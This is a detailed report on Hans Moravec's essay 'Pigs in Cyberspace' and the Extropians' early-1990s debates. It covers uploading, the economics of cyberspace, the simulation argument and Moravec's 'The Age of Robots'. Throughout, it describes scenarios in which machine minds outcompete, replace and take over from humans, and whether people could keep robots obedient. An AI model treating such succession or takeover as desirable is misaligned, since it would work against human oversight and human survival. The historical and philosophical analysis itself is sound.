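# Hans Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace" and the Extropians' debate over robot successors

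## Moravec, the Extropians and how the essay came to be published

"Pigs in Cyberspace" is a short essay about the distant future of intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote it in 1992, and the magazine *Extropy* printed it the following year. Moravec argues that intelligent machines will spread through space and turn whatever they occupy into computation, and that human minds will either fail to compete there or change until they are no longer human. The people behind *Extropy* called themselves Extropians. They were technological optimists, mostly libertarian, and from 1991 they had an electronic mailing list on which they argued about how fast such machines would take over, whether people could control them, and whether being succeeded by them would be bad.

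In this report, *succession* means the replacement of biological humans by machine minds as the leading form of intelligence. *Uploading* means moving a human mind from its brain into a computer, which Moravec calls "downloading" in the essay. Uploading looked like a way to survive succession, because a person who had become a machine might inherit the universe along with the other machines.

### Moravec and *Mind Children*

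Moravec was born in Austria in 1948, went to school in Canada and built robots as a child. One of them, a light-seeking mechanical turtle, won him first prize at a Montreal science fair, according to the introduction to Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. In the 1970s, as a doctoral student at Stanford, he helped design planetary rovers for NASA. His 1980 thesis was about a robot cart that carried a television camera and found its way around obstacles under the control of a large computer. He then joined the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His laboratory there equipped robots with sonar and a pair of television cameras so that they could map their surroundings, plan routes and keep track of their own position, as he describes in *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from his book *Mind Children*.

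The central claim of *Mind Children* (1988) is that intelligent machines will be humanity's offspring. In Moravec's account, evolution at first stored information only in DNA. Later it produced nervous systems that could learn within a lifetime, and eventually people, who could pass on what they had learned through language. Culture now develops much faster than biological evolution. It produces machines, and Moravec expected their minds to match human ones within about fifty years. Culture could then continue without human bodies, and the machines would design smarter progeny of their own. Moravec meant "children" seriously. Tom Easton explained in *The Reference Library* (1999), his book column in the magazine *Analog*, that Moravec thought of robots as creations of our minds, just as our children are creations of our bodies, and that since our minds make us most distinctively human, robots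 would be our children in the more important sense.

Moravec disliked the idea of being outdone by these children. In *After Life* he complains that a long life loses much of its point if people must spend it listening to ultra-intelligent machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. He considered genetic engineering as a remedy but thought it too weak. Protein is stable only within a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, so even a redesigned human would compare poorly with a machine, especially away from Earth. That left moving the mind itself into a machine. "Pigs in Cyberspace" discusses what would happen to such a mind.

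John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who had supervised Moravec's doctorate, recommended *Mind Children* to Harvard University Press in a letter filed as *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), chiefly because it held many interesting ideas. He expected most readers to find some of them convincing and others not. In *The New Yorker*, Brad Leithauser treated the book in *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989) as a proposal to redraw the tree of life so that the split between plants and animals was no longer the primary one. By 1992 the book had been translated into German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

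### The Extropians

Max More, who founded the movement, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford in the mid-1980s. While there, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Morrow, with whom he developed the Extropian ideas, according to a cover article in *The Observer* (1995). They published the first issue of *Extropy* in the late summer of 1988 and, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), printed fifty copies. The mailing list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994.

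They coined "extropy" as an opposite to entropy. In *Principles of Extropy* (2003), a late version of the movement's creed, More defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement, and says he means it as a metaphor, not a real force. The first version of the principles dates from 1990. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (2013), More presents them as the first fully developed philosophy of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to move beyond their present form and limits. For Extropians, this meant choosing for themselves to pursue much longer lives, better brains, new bodies and, eventually, uploading.

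Extropian doctrine was political as well as technological. Goertzel, an AI researcher who was close to one prominent Extropian, quotes principles that prefer "exchange over compulsion" and oppose authoritarian control. He adds that the doctrine explicitly ruled out socialist Extropians, and that the great majority wanted to abolish government entirely or nearly so. He was writing as a critic in 2000, so his account might fit the later movement better than the one that first read Moravec's essay. But the early issues of the magazine support his account. The index in Reboil's *Extropy* includes "Our Enemy, 'The State'", "Privately Produced Law" and "Order Without Orderers", all from before 1993.

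These readers had reason to take the essay seriously, because they already knew its author and most of them shared its premises. More, then still writing as Max T. O'Connor, had reviewed *Mind Children* in the second issue, and the ninth carried a piece by Moravec on time travel and computing and an article by David Justin Ross on uploading consciousness. Goertzel calls Moravec "an Extropian stalwart and hero". The minds in the essay run on computers, improve themselves at will and trade with one another in something like a free market. A reader who distrusted markets, or who thought that no computer could hold a mind, could reject those premises, but an Extropian had to find a fault later in the argument or accept that free exchange and self-improvement might together bring humanity to an end.

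According to *a double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the list's prominent members included the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who both later became known for their work on the dangers of AI.

### From a librarians' conference to *Extropy*

The essay began as a talk to librarians. In August 1991 Robert Jacobson forwarded *CFP* (1991), a call for papers from the Library and Information Technology Association, a division of the American Library Association. The division was planning a session for the 1992 conference in San Francisco, with Moravec and the science-fiction writers David Brin and Bruce Sterling as the speakers. The organizers wanted their audience to think beyond automating text, to a future in which people's dealings with information machines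 would be "distinctly personal and symbiotic".

Moravec wrote his text in May 1992, before the session, and later said that his talk had been similar. The other two speakers, Sterling and Brin, responded to him that day, and theirs are the earliest reactions on record. In *Free as Air, Free As Water, Free As Knowledge* (1992), Sterling called him "a true fount of weird ideas" and conceded that he made some sense technically, though perhaps not politically or socially. Sterling thought that religious fundamentalists would want to kill anyone who really built a digital afterlife, and that many filmgoers would see Moravec as the future architect of Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films. Sterling was joking, but he raised a serious objection, that people who expect to be made obsolete may resist. Moravec had also suggested that the present might be a replay in some far greater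 mind, and in *Gaia, Freedom, and Human Nature* Brin asked why such a mind would bother with the twentieth century. He answered that this might be the period in which a mob of smart animals got themselves under control and became fit ancestors for whatever came next.

The essay first reached print in a book from the session, Miller and Wolf's *Thinking robots, an aware internet, and cyberpunk librarians* (1992), a volume of 200 pages that the association brought out in Chicago. A database of old predictions at Elon University quotes the essay from page 15 of it. (The database also places the conference in Chicago, apparently by confusion with the publisher's address.)

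On October 4, 1992, Jason Asbahr, in Houston, posted the essay to Usenet, the network of public discussion groups that predates the web. He posted it as *Hans Moravec's Speech* (1992) for readers who had enjoyed Sterling's talk, which somebody else had already posted. In a short note above the essay, Moravec said he hoped that his current work would lead within the decade to practical robots "that can at least clean", and he announced a sequel to *Mind Children*, *The Age of Mind*, which Bantam would publish in about a year. Bantam later cancelled it. Easton, who had read the manuscript for review, described the cancellation in a message that reached the Extropians in April 1997 as Eugene Leitl's *FYI:psychoceramics* (1997). Oxford University Press eventually published Moravec's next book, *Robot*. In the meantime, a chapter of the planned sequel, "The Age of Robots", had reached the Extropians,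 and it plays a larger part in their surviving debates than the essay does.

Carnegie Mellon lists the magazine version of Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1993) under *Extropy*, volume 4, number 2, March 1993. This was the tenth issue overall, and the essay fills pages 5 to 7, directly after More's editorial. The rest of *Extropy* (1993) gives a fair idea of the company it kept:

- Hal Finney on protecting privacy with electronic cash
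- More on "technological self-transformation"
- the first part of Dave Krieger's interview with Mark Miller of Xanadu, an early hypertext project
- J. Storrs Hall on nanocomputers
- reviews of two books about Ayn Rand and her philosophy, of Drexler's *Nanosystems* and of a life of the physicist Richard Feynman

More's article, which appeared a few pages after Moravec's, described a person who grows into something greater but stays recognizably a person. By Goertzel's account, More used Nietzsche's *Übermensch* as a model for the ideal Extropian and insisted that such a being would "exude benevolence". Moravec had instead described minds that drop one human trait after another because each takes too many resources to run.

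That month Moravec was also a keynote speaker at Vision-21, a NASA-sponsored symposium in Westlake, Ohio, on March 30 and 31. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for the same meeting, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterward.

Twenty years later More and Vita-More reprinted the essay as chapter 17 of *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013). Their note on its origin correctly cites the 1993 issue of *Extropy* but also describes the chapter as the edited transcript of a talk from August 1997. That cannot be right, because Asbahr had posted practically the same words in 1992. The description would fit the previous chapter, an informal talk by Minsky, and may have been moved from there by mistake. The copy on Moravec's own website,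 *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), differs from the others only in small points of wording. For example, Moravec writes there that no "vestige of our original body" survives the move into a machine, while in the Usenet text and the reprint he writes that no physical vestige of "our original body or brain" does.

In all of these versions, the word "pigs" appears only in the title, and Moravec's 1992 note does not explain it. The nearest thing to a reference to pigs in the text is the closing phrase, in which people can only "wallow in the scenery".

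### What is left of the mailing list

A LessWrong contributor called Deku-shrub collected most of the magazine's issues from 1988 to 1996 and put them online. Much less survives of the mailing list, where the Extropians argued from day to day. In August 1996 a subscriber asked about archives, and More (1996) replied that there was none for the first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Privacy was part of the reason. Harvey Newstrom, an early member, later recalled that the list had once been open only to paying members, who were not allowed to copy messages to anyone else. Yudkowsky (1999), on hearing that nobody had kept the messages from the early years, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

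Some of the list's messages survive in digests, which bundled many messages into one mailing. The copy of the *Extropians Digest* (1993) for August 1 is addressed to more@usc.edu, so it probably comes from More's own mailbox. Its topics include cryonics organizations, intellectual property and school choice. A July digest from the Extropy Institute (1993), the organization that More had set up to run the movement, shows how much subscribers wrote. It comes to about 70,000 bytes, the length of a long magazine article. Other messages survive because somebody forwarded them outside the list. James Wilson's *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)* (1994), for instance, is preserved only on the Cypherpunks list, a neighboring forum about cryptography.

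The record is much fuller from 1996 on, and *a double feature on the extropians* notes with surprise how much of today's argument about AI and existential risk was already in it. For the years just after Moravec's essay, a gap in the record isn't evidence that the list was quiet. The best surviving exchange about Moravec took place in July 1993, four months after the essay appeared in *Extropy*, and was about "The Age of Robots". Part of that chapter reworks the essay, and Moravec joined in to defend it. Any discussion of "Pigs in Cyberspace" itself on the list that spring is lost unless other subscribers kept their mail.

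## What the essay argues, step by step

"Pigs in Cyberspace" begins with robots settling space and ends with the claim that its readers are probably living inside some later mind's memory of the past. Most of the middle is about competition for computing capacity.

### Robots run out of frontier

Machines have already gone farther into space than people, and Moravec expects them to take over space as they become smarter. Organizations of robots will spread out and rebuild whatever they occupy. At first they can grow by claiming empty territory, but once little of it remains, they can grow only by getting more out of the matter they already hold. Moravec compares this to the miniaturization that made the computers of 1992 a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Eventually, the settled part of the universe becomes what he calls a cyberspace, where all matter either stores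 useful data or takes part in a useful calculation.

The argument depends on competition continuing after the frontier closes, and listeners questioned this when Moravec presented his views at the Vision-21 symposium. According to notes taken by Marc Millis of NASA's Lewis Research Center, they asked whether practically immortal minds would still have a drive to compete, and whether a huge collective mind might get bogged down like a bureaucracy. Someone suggested that the machines might become addicted to artificial pleasures and so be harmless.

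According to the notes, Moravec assumed that machines would inherit a competitive drive from their origins as products built to dominate markets, but he doesn't need to assume one. If some machines stop growing and others continue, the growing ones will end up with most of the matter, whatever the typical machine wants. He made the point more generally in an article that Robin Hanson quoted to the Extropians in 2000, writing that in the long run "survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing", because competitors keep raising the standard. This deals with the addicts and the bureaucracies, but not with another possibility that the audience raised, that all the machines might merge into one giant thought process. A single mind would have no competitors, so the rest of Moravec's argument would not apply to it.

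Cyberspace would also seem to grow as its inhabitants sped up. Signals travel no faster than light, so the faster a mind thinks, the longer a message seems to take. Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, imagined "mind children" that think a million times faster than people. To such a mind, the roughly 1.28 seconds light takes to reach the Moon would seem like just under fifteen days, and a reply would seem to take a month. A person today would wait that long for a reply from someone about 2,600 times as far away as the Sun. Moravec later says that an uploaded mind might keep its parts in different places, but parts as far apart as the Earth and the Moon could hardly think together at that speed.

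### How many people would fit

Moravec estimates the capacity of a cyberspace by counting atoms.

| Quantity | Moravec's figure | How he gets it |
|---|---|---|
| One human mind | 10^15 bits | his upper estimate for a brain |
| The same mind with a body and surroundings | 10^18 bits | a thousand times more |
| A city of a million such people | 10^24 bits | 10^6 × 10^18 |
| Atoms in the solar system | 10^56 | stated without a derivation |
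| Cities in the solar system | 10^30 | 100 atoms per bit gives 10^54 bits, divided by 10^24 |
| Cities in a galaxy | 10^41 | 10^11 stars |
| Cities in the visible universe | 10^51 | 10^11 galaxies |

The last figure should be 10^52, since 10^41 times 10^11 is 10^52. The mistake is Moravec's own and doesn't affect his argument. It might look like a typing error in the copy on his website, which has lost its superscripts, but the text that Asbahr posted in 1992 and the version that More and Vita-More printed both have the exponents intact and give 10^51.

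The estimate is also robust to larger changes. Nearly all of the solar system's atoms are in the Sun, so reaching Moravec's figure would require dismantling it. The planets alone contain roughly 10^54 atoms, which would hold 10^28 cities, still a million times the number of stars in the visible universe. Moravec also assumes a conservative storage density of one bit per hundred atoms. He cites a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein that puts the limit for a single hydrogen atom at about a megabyte, which is some 800 million times denser.

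Running a mind takes energy and gives off heat, so storage alone is not enough. J. Storrs Hall discussed this problem in a 1994 *Extropy* article on computers with molecular parts, which More and Vita-More placed directly after Moravec's essay. Hall had designed such a computer and then found that, for its volume, it would give off as much heat as a low-grade explosive. Because the physical limit applies to erasing information, he concluded that designers would have to make computation as nearly reversible as possible. Moravec mentions "minimum-energy" computation, but he estimates how many people a solar system could store, and it could run far fewer of them at once if heat were the constraint.

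### From a harness to an uploaded mind

Moravec next explains how a human mind could enter this cyberspace. He starts with a harness that controls everything its wearer senses and measures every movement. In telepresence, the harness is connected to a distant robot, and the wearer sees through the robot's cameras and moves its limbs. In virtual reality, a simulated body in a simulated place replaces the robot. Moravec expects that within a few decades people will spend more time in remote and virtual places than in their immediate surroundings. He predicts that as their bodies age, they will strengthen the signal, then connect their nerves directly to the electronics, and eventually do without most of the body.

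That leaves a brain on life support. When the brain also starts to fail, electronic parts replace it bit by bit, each working at least as well as the tissue it replaces. Eventually no tissue remains, but "our thoughts and awareness continue". Moravec's book *Mind Children* has a quicker version, which the essay *Pattern Identity* summarizes. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and lays a hand containing microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimeters. In the book, the surgeon then simulates that layer, removes it and goes on to the next.

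The gradual version is persuasive because no single replacement seems enough to end anyone's life. But it works only if the new parts preserve whatever matters about the old ones. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues against taking seriously the idea that we live in a simulation, and one of his reasons also applies to gradual replacement. He suspects that experience depends on biology, in particular on electrical oscillations in living neurons, and a computer could represent these oscillations without having them.

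The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), he appeals to his older "fading qualia" argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). If experience depended on the tissue, it would have to fade as the neurons were replaced, while the patient, whose brain still worked the same way, kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. Godfrey-Smith doubts that anyone could replace neurons in this way without changing the patient's behavior. Chalmers answers that the replacement doesn't have to be perfect. Neurons are noisy, so a brain cannot rely on their exact timing, and an artificial neuron only needs to be as precise as the noise allows.

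Chalmers suspects that such operations may become real within decades and would then provide evidence. I think patients' reports that their experience was fading would be strong evidence against Moravec, but reports of no change would not settle the matter. A brain that worked the same way would produce the same reports whether or not the patient's experience had faded.

Moravec takes a further step that gradual replacement does not support. He writes that once the mind is a pattern on hardware, it can move to other hardware as a program does. But a computer moves a program by copying it, and the original can keep running. Two minds would then have an equal claim to be the patient. In *Mind Children* Moravec answered that a person is the pattern, whatever material carries it. A reader who rejects that answer can still accept the slow replacement of a brain, but has no reason to accept being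 copied.

### Minds that never had a body

Uploaded people would still need at least a simulated body. Moravec points out that people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. A chess program doesn't need a body, even a simulated one. It has no information about wooden pieces or the opponent's stare, and it works on a compact mathematical description of the position. Moravec writes that, for all practical purposes, its consciousness "is pure chess".

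Moravec describes what a chess program represents and treats this as what it experiences, but he gives no argument that the program is conscious at all. Minsky's view of consciousness would not have helped him much. In the talk that More and Vita-More printed just before the essay, Minsky calls consciousness "thirty-odd different things" under one name. He thinks most of them consist of parts of the brain keeping records of what other parts have just done. His example is a man who imagines two ways to reach a light bulb, remembers both and compares them. A chess program does something similar with moves. But Minsky also holds that anyone who understands a thing in only one way doesn't understand it at all, and a chess program has only one way of understanding chess.

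The next part of the argument doesn't depend on any of this. A program can win customers from a human whether or not it feels anything, and Moravec needs the example only to show that a capable mind can do without a body. Consciousness matters again at the end, where he claims that simulated people would be truly alive.

### The market for memory and computing time

Moravec now imagines programs at least as clever as people in physics, engineering, art and business, as well as chess. They share cyberspace with uploaded humans, and all of them earn their living in "something of a free market way", trading their work for memory and computing time. Some convert raw matter into cyberspace, others design better computers or sell mental abilities, and others act as agents, bankers or artists. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures, much as companies do.

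Moravec argues that an uploaded person would do badly in cyberspace, like a deep-sea diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. Other programs would have to appear to the person as animals or demons, and accounts as piles of gold, and maintaining each illusion would cost money. By his storage figures, a mind without a body needs 10^15 bits, while a mind with a simulated body and surroundings needs 10^18. If 10^15 bits rent for a dollar a day and each mind earns ten dollars a day for the same work, the first pays one dollar and saves nine, while the second owes a thousand dollars and falls 990 short.

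In practice the gap would probably be smaller. Moravec counts separate surroundings for each of a city's million inhabitants, although they could share the streets. He also describes an arrangement that needs less computation, in which the computer drops the full simulation and supplies only the details a person notices. Uploaded people could avoid most of the computation this way and hardly feel the difference.

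Moravec next argues that even without a full body simulation, people would think less efficiently than AIs built for their tasks, so they might buy programs from the AIs to replace their own "innermost mental processes". They would gradually come to resemble the AIs. He says that the resulting mind, however wonderful, "could in no sense be considered any longer human". He had earlier used gradual replacement to argue that a person can survive the loss of a brain, but those electronic neurons did the same job as the old ones, while the purchased programs do a different one. This explains why the mind stops being human, but leaves open whether the person survives. Someone who changes slowly and willingly over a thousand years might still be the same person, though no longer human.

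All of this pressure comes from a market that Moravec asks the reader to suppose, and he does not show that it must arise. Trade requires some protection against theft, since otherwise a strong mind could take a weak one's memory without paying. So cyberspace would need property rules and someone to enforce them, and the enforcer could also guarantee every mind a minimum of memory.

That minimum would take very little matter. On Moravec's figures, eight billion people with complete bodies and surroundings would need 8 × 10^27 bits. At a hundred atoms per bit, that is about sixteen tonnes of carbon, less than one part in 10^26 of the solar system's atoms. Running the simulations would also take energy. Moravec could reply that fierce competition would leave nothing to spare even for this, but his last step requires minds with spare resources, because they use an "infinitesimal fraction" of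 their energy to contemplate the human past. Minds that could remember humanity in such detail would also have enough resources to preserve it.

By Millis's account, Moravec did consider a deal of this kind at Vision-21, in which the machines would take the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and give people an improved synthetic environment in return. He thought that people would still have to compete there, and so would still lose the layers of sense and movement that keep one person separate from another. This follows only if the deal doesn't protect them from competition. As an alternative, he suggested that pockets of humanity might survive in a universe of machines. The notes compare these people to the Muppets' "Pigs in Space", a recurring television sketch about pigs on a spaceship and very likely the source of the essay's title.

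### Is the present a replay?

In the last paragraph, Moravec turns to the superminds' memories. A supermind might occasionally think about a particular human, as people occasionally think about a particular bacterium. If it did so in enough detail, it would recreate the person's body, thoughts and feelings, and the person would be as alive in the simulation as anywhere else. As minds became more numerous and powerful, they would replay all of human history many times, often with changes, even if they gave the past very little attention. Moravec concludes that the present moment "almost certainly is" such a replay, and most likely one of events that never physically happened.

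By his figures, the replays would need little of the solar system's storage capacity. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived, and storing them at 10^18 bits each would take 10^29 bits. One part in 10^20 of the capacity would hold a hundred thousand copies of them all.

The essay leaves out why the existence of many replays would mean we are probably in one. Moravec gave the reason in a 1995 interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*. He said robots will recreate us any number of times, while "the original version of our world exists, at most, only once". If there are nine replays and one original, a person who cannot tell them apart should be 90% confident of being in a replay, and almost certain if there are a million replays.

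Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, published in 2003, uses the same kind of counting but reaches a weaker conclusion. As Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates it, at least one of these is true:

1. Humanity will very likely die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
2. Posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

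Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* set out the formula behind this. Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that take an interest in such simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

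If one civilization in a hundred survives (f_P), one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (f_I), and each of these runs a million, the product is 100 and f_sim is about 99%. If only one survivor in a billion is interested, f_sim falls to about 0.001%. Moravec assumes that neither f_P nor f_I is tiny, while Bostrom leaves open the possibility that either one is. David Brin's question in 1992, why a great mind would bother with the twentieth century, was in effect about f_I.

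Bostrom also states two assumptions that Moravec leaves implicit, that a computer can support consciousness and that a mature civilization would have enough computing power. The second is easier to satisfy than it seems, because a simulation needs to include only what its inhabitants notice. Moravec had proposed the same shortcut for uploaded people. Bostrom gives the third alternative a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a number. The philosopher Teruji Thomas therefore distinguishes Bostrom's argument from the "classic argument" it suggests, which concludes outright that we are simulated. Moravec had made the classic argument years earlier.

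In Boing Boing's *Hans Moravec on living inside a simulation* (2007), Platt complained that in the 1990s Moravec had proposed "exactly the same concept" as Bostrom. Platt is right about the counting argument but overlooks Bostrom's three alternatives. Bostrom says he worked out the argument on the way to a gym at Yale, after years of studying probability and the future of technology, and his account doesn't mention Moravec. Chalmers's appendix on Bostrom's formula doesn't mention him either, though Chalmers has named Moravec's *Mind Children* as a probable influence on his early ideas about machines that design smarter machines.

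Chalmers thinks Bostrom's list of alternatives is too short. For example, conscious simulations might be impossible, or the makers of simulations might avoid creating conscious beings. Unsimulated people might also outnumber simulated ones if posthumans restaged history with living organisms on other planets. He calls such possibilities "sim blockers", and any of them would stop Moravec's argument too.

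Godfrey-Smith relies on two of these obstacles, the difficulty of making simulations conscious and the lack of a motive for making so many. Chalmers replied that even if each obstacle had only a 10% chance of being overcome, there would still be a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated, which is enough to take seriously. In *Simulation Scenarios Reply to Chalmers*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) answered that he thinks such simulations are far less likely than that to be created in huge numbers.

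He also objects that people who suspect they are in a simulation have no reason to trust their memories or background knowledge, including what they know about computers. Bostrom can reply that if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, our evidence about computers is sound and his argument works. At least one of the three alternatives is therefore true in either case. Moravec cannot give this reply, because he asserts the third alternative by itself. He weakens his case further by saying that our history is probably invented, since his reasons for expecting superminds come from that history: the progress of computers, the growth of companies and the behavior of robots in space.

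## The 1993 debate: how fast robots would take over and who would control them

"Pigs in Cyberspace" opens with robots already spreading into space and doesn't explain how they would first overtake people on Earth. Moravec covered that earlier period in *The Age of Robots*, a chapter of his next book that he sent to the Extropians in the summer of 1993 (Moravec 1993). He predicted that robots would reach human competence between 2030 and 2040, and that people would then live in retirement on what the robots earned. Subscribers questioned his economics, his politics and his belief that people could keep such machines obedient. Max More later included the chapter in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference (Moravec 1994).

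### Four generations of robots

Moravec began by observing that computers had long been better at reasoning than at controlling robots. In the early 1970s, programs that proved theorems or solved calculus problems did about as well as college freshmen, while a robot running the most advanced software of the day could spend hours locating a handful of blocks and lifting them. The gap remained in 1993. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but a robot that could find and move the physical pieces would have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain do both very efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are bad at it but hadn't noticed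 because they had no competitors.

Moravec used the retina to estimate how much computing a robot would need. The retina's four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, and programs for robot vision do much the same. He calculated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match the retina's results at the same speed. He multiplied this by ten thousand for the whole brain and got ten trillion operations a second. The method assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, and that a program has to match only the brain's results, not the workings of individual cells. Moravec repeated the figure for the retina a year later in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*.

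Computer power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years, or doubling about every two years, and Moravec expected this to continue. He predicted four generations of "universal robots", mass-produced machines that run different programs for different physical jobs. He measured their computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Years | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
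|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Finding and handling objects, moving around |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating its surroundings |
| 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

Each generation of robots would do for itself what factory supercomputers had done for the previous one. A first-generation robot might clean a house, but it could not learn. If it failed at a job because part of the kitchen was too cramped, its owner would have to rearrange the kitchen or get new software. A second-generation robot would find its own way after some false starts. A third-generation robot would foresee its mistakes by running a simulation slightly ahead of real time. It could also practice a new job in simulation, or watch a person do the job and imitate them. A fourth-generation robot would reason about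 the simulation. If it heard that the bath was running, it would foresee the overflow and turn off the tap. It would also accept orders as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot".

The last figure in the timetable, three million MIPS for robots of the 2030s, looks like a mistake. Thirtyfold growth per decade would give them about 30 million. Three million is also less than the ten million MIPS (ten trillion operations a second) that Moravec thought it would take to match a human brain.

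### Who gets the money?

Moravec expected robots to take over so much work that the average working day would shrink almost to nothing. People might still earn a living by entertaining one another, but the money to pay them would have to come from farming and manufacturing, where the owners of the robots would be the ones with money to spend. Everyone else would then depend on a small class of hereditary capitalists, and Moravec thought voters would refuse to accept this. He expected them to tax the robot companies to pay themselves a pension, and to gradually lower the retirement age toward birth.

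Some Extropians were already worried about jobs. On July 16 Hanson had asked the list to name the biggest problems they expected from future technologies, according to that day's Extropians Digest. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, thought that machines might replace 90% of the workforce in the first fifteen years of "real" robotics while the owners kept the profits. Edward O'Connell, a science-fiction writer who called himself "only barely Extropian", feared a huge underclass that nobody would employ. As he understood it, the usual view on the list was that new jobs always appear, and that people are out of work because unions, minimum wages and welfare keep them from accepting what the available jobs pay.

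Paul Whitmore found a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" in these messages. He pointed out that medicine, economics, ecology and mathematics were nowhere near running out of interesting problems. He added that there would always be more possible goods than anyone could make, so people could specialize in choosing among them, much as Americans had become expert consumers of what Japan produced. Dave Krieger agreed with much of this but replied that the American arrangement couldn't last, because the consumers were paying for it out of their capital. Whitmore's argument about unsolved problems has a similar weakness, since those problems give people work only as long as robots cannot solve them more cheaply.

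Hanson reviewed the chapter in the Extropians Digest on July 25 and found Moravec "a bit sloppier" in economics and political science than in physics. Moravec had claimed that money would pile up in the robot industries. Hanson answered that the owners would spend what their robots earned, though Moravec had corrected himself on this a paragraph later. Hanson's more important objection was that people could protect themselves by diversifying, so a fall in the value of labor need not make some of them much poorer than others. He added that most people on the list would not advocate "such socialism".

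In a second message that day, Hanson explained that rich people's choice to go on working depends on whether their wealth makes their own labor more productive or replaces it. A simple model, used here as an illustration, shows the difference. Suppose that a person has T hours, works L of them, and wants to maximize the product of consumption and free time. If capital multiplies the output of each hour by K, the person maximizes K × L × (T − L) and should work half the time, however large K is. If robots instead add S hours of labor equal to the person's own, the person maximizes (L + S) × (T − L). The best L is then (T − S)/2, which reaches zero when S equals T, so one robot that works as many hours as its owner has available is enough to make the owner stop working.

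Hanson also concluded that a person with enough "slave" capital shouldn't work much, and *If Uploads Come First*, his 1994 article, compares loyal human-level AIs to a hundred skilled slaves. He and Moravec therefore agreed that owners of such robots would be idle, but disagreed about people who owned none. Moravec replied that many people are not equipped to invest successfully and that even clever investors can be unlucky. Someone whose investments fail when labor is almost worthless has no way to start again. Diversification makes this less likely, but only for people who own investments before wages collapse. Moravec's chapter includes a proposal that would cover everyone else. James Albus, an automation expert at the National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries.

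Neither plan works unless the machines' earnings belong to people. The point came up again on the list in 1998, in the thread *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. One subscriber argued that if AIs were slaves, their unpaid work would make all of humanity as rich as aristocrats. If the machines kept their wages, the economy might grow just as fast without making anyone else richer.

### A tame Earth and a wild space

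In Moravec's plan, robots on Earth would have no vote. Their software would contain all of corporate law, and law-abiding companies would join forces against any that broke it. People who wanted to become robots, or to grow far beyond human limits, would have to give up their pension, vote, police protection and right to live on Earth in return for enough money to settle in space. Moravec called these people Exes, and used the same name for company divisions in space whose parent firms had failed. Exes would be free to redesign themselves, and those that fell behind would probably be eaten by their neighbors. But he expected most quarrels to end in compromise or merger, and an immortal mind that could remember billions of others would have good reason to protect its reputation.

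Hanson thought this made "a nice SF story" but that space and Earth were not different enough to have such different rules. He asked why voters who could impose laws on robots on Earth could not do so in the rest of the solar system, and why competition that ruined slow-growing welfare states in space would not also ruin one on Earth. He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had set one on Earth and the other in space.

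Moravec largely conceded the point in his reply, in the Extropians Digest of July 27. In the "easiest future", he wrote, robots would take over at the first opportunity and biology would be "a dead duck". The protected Earth was a way to hold out "a little longer" by clever engineering of robots and society. He thought its "wimpy welfare system" was organized well enough to defend the planet for a time, but could not make headway against life in space. The chapter partly answers Hanson's first question. Companies far from human customers and tax collectors would seldom face situations covered by their built-in laws, and they would keep altering themselves without any voters to direct the changes. But this makes his second question harder to answer, because the unregulated minds would be growing faster nearby.

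On the same day, Moravec posted the beginning of chapter 5, in which Earth loses its protection. Much of it reworks "Pigs in Cyberspace", with the Exes as the competitors and the same storage estimates and replays of human history. Moravec also adds a calculation, based on Bekenstein's limit, that the mass of one human body could store 10^45 bits, enough for a quadrillion minds, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of a human mind.

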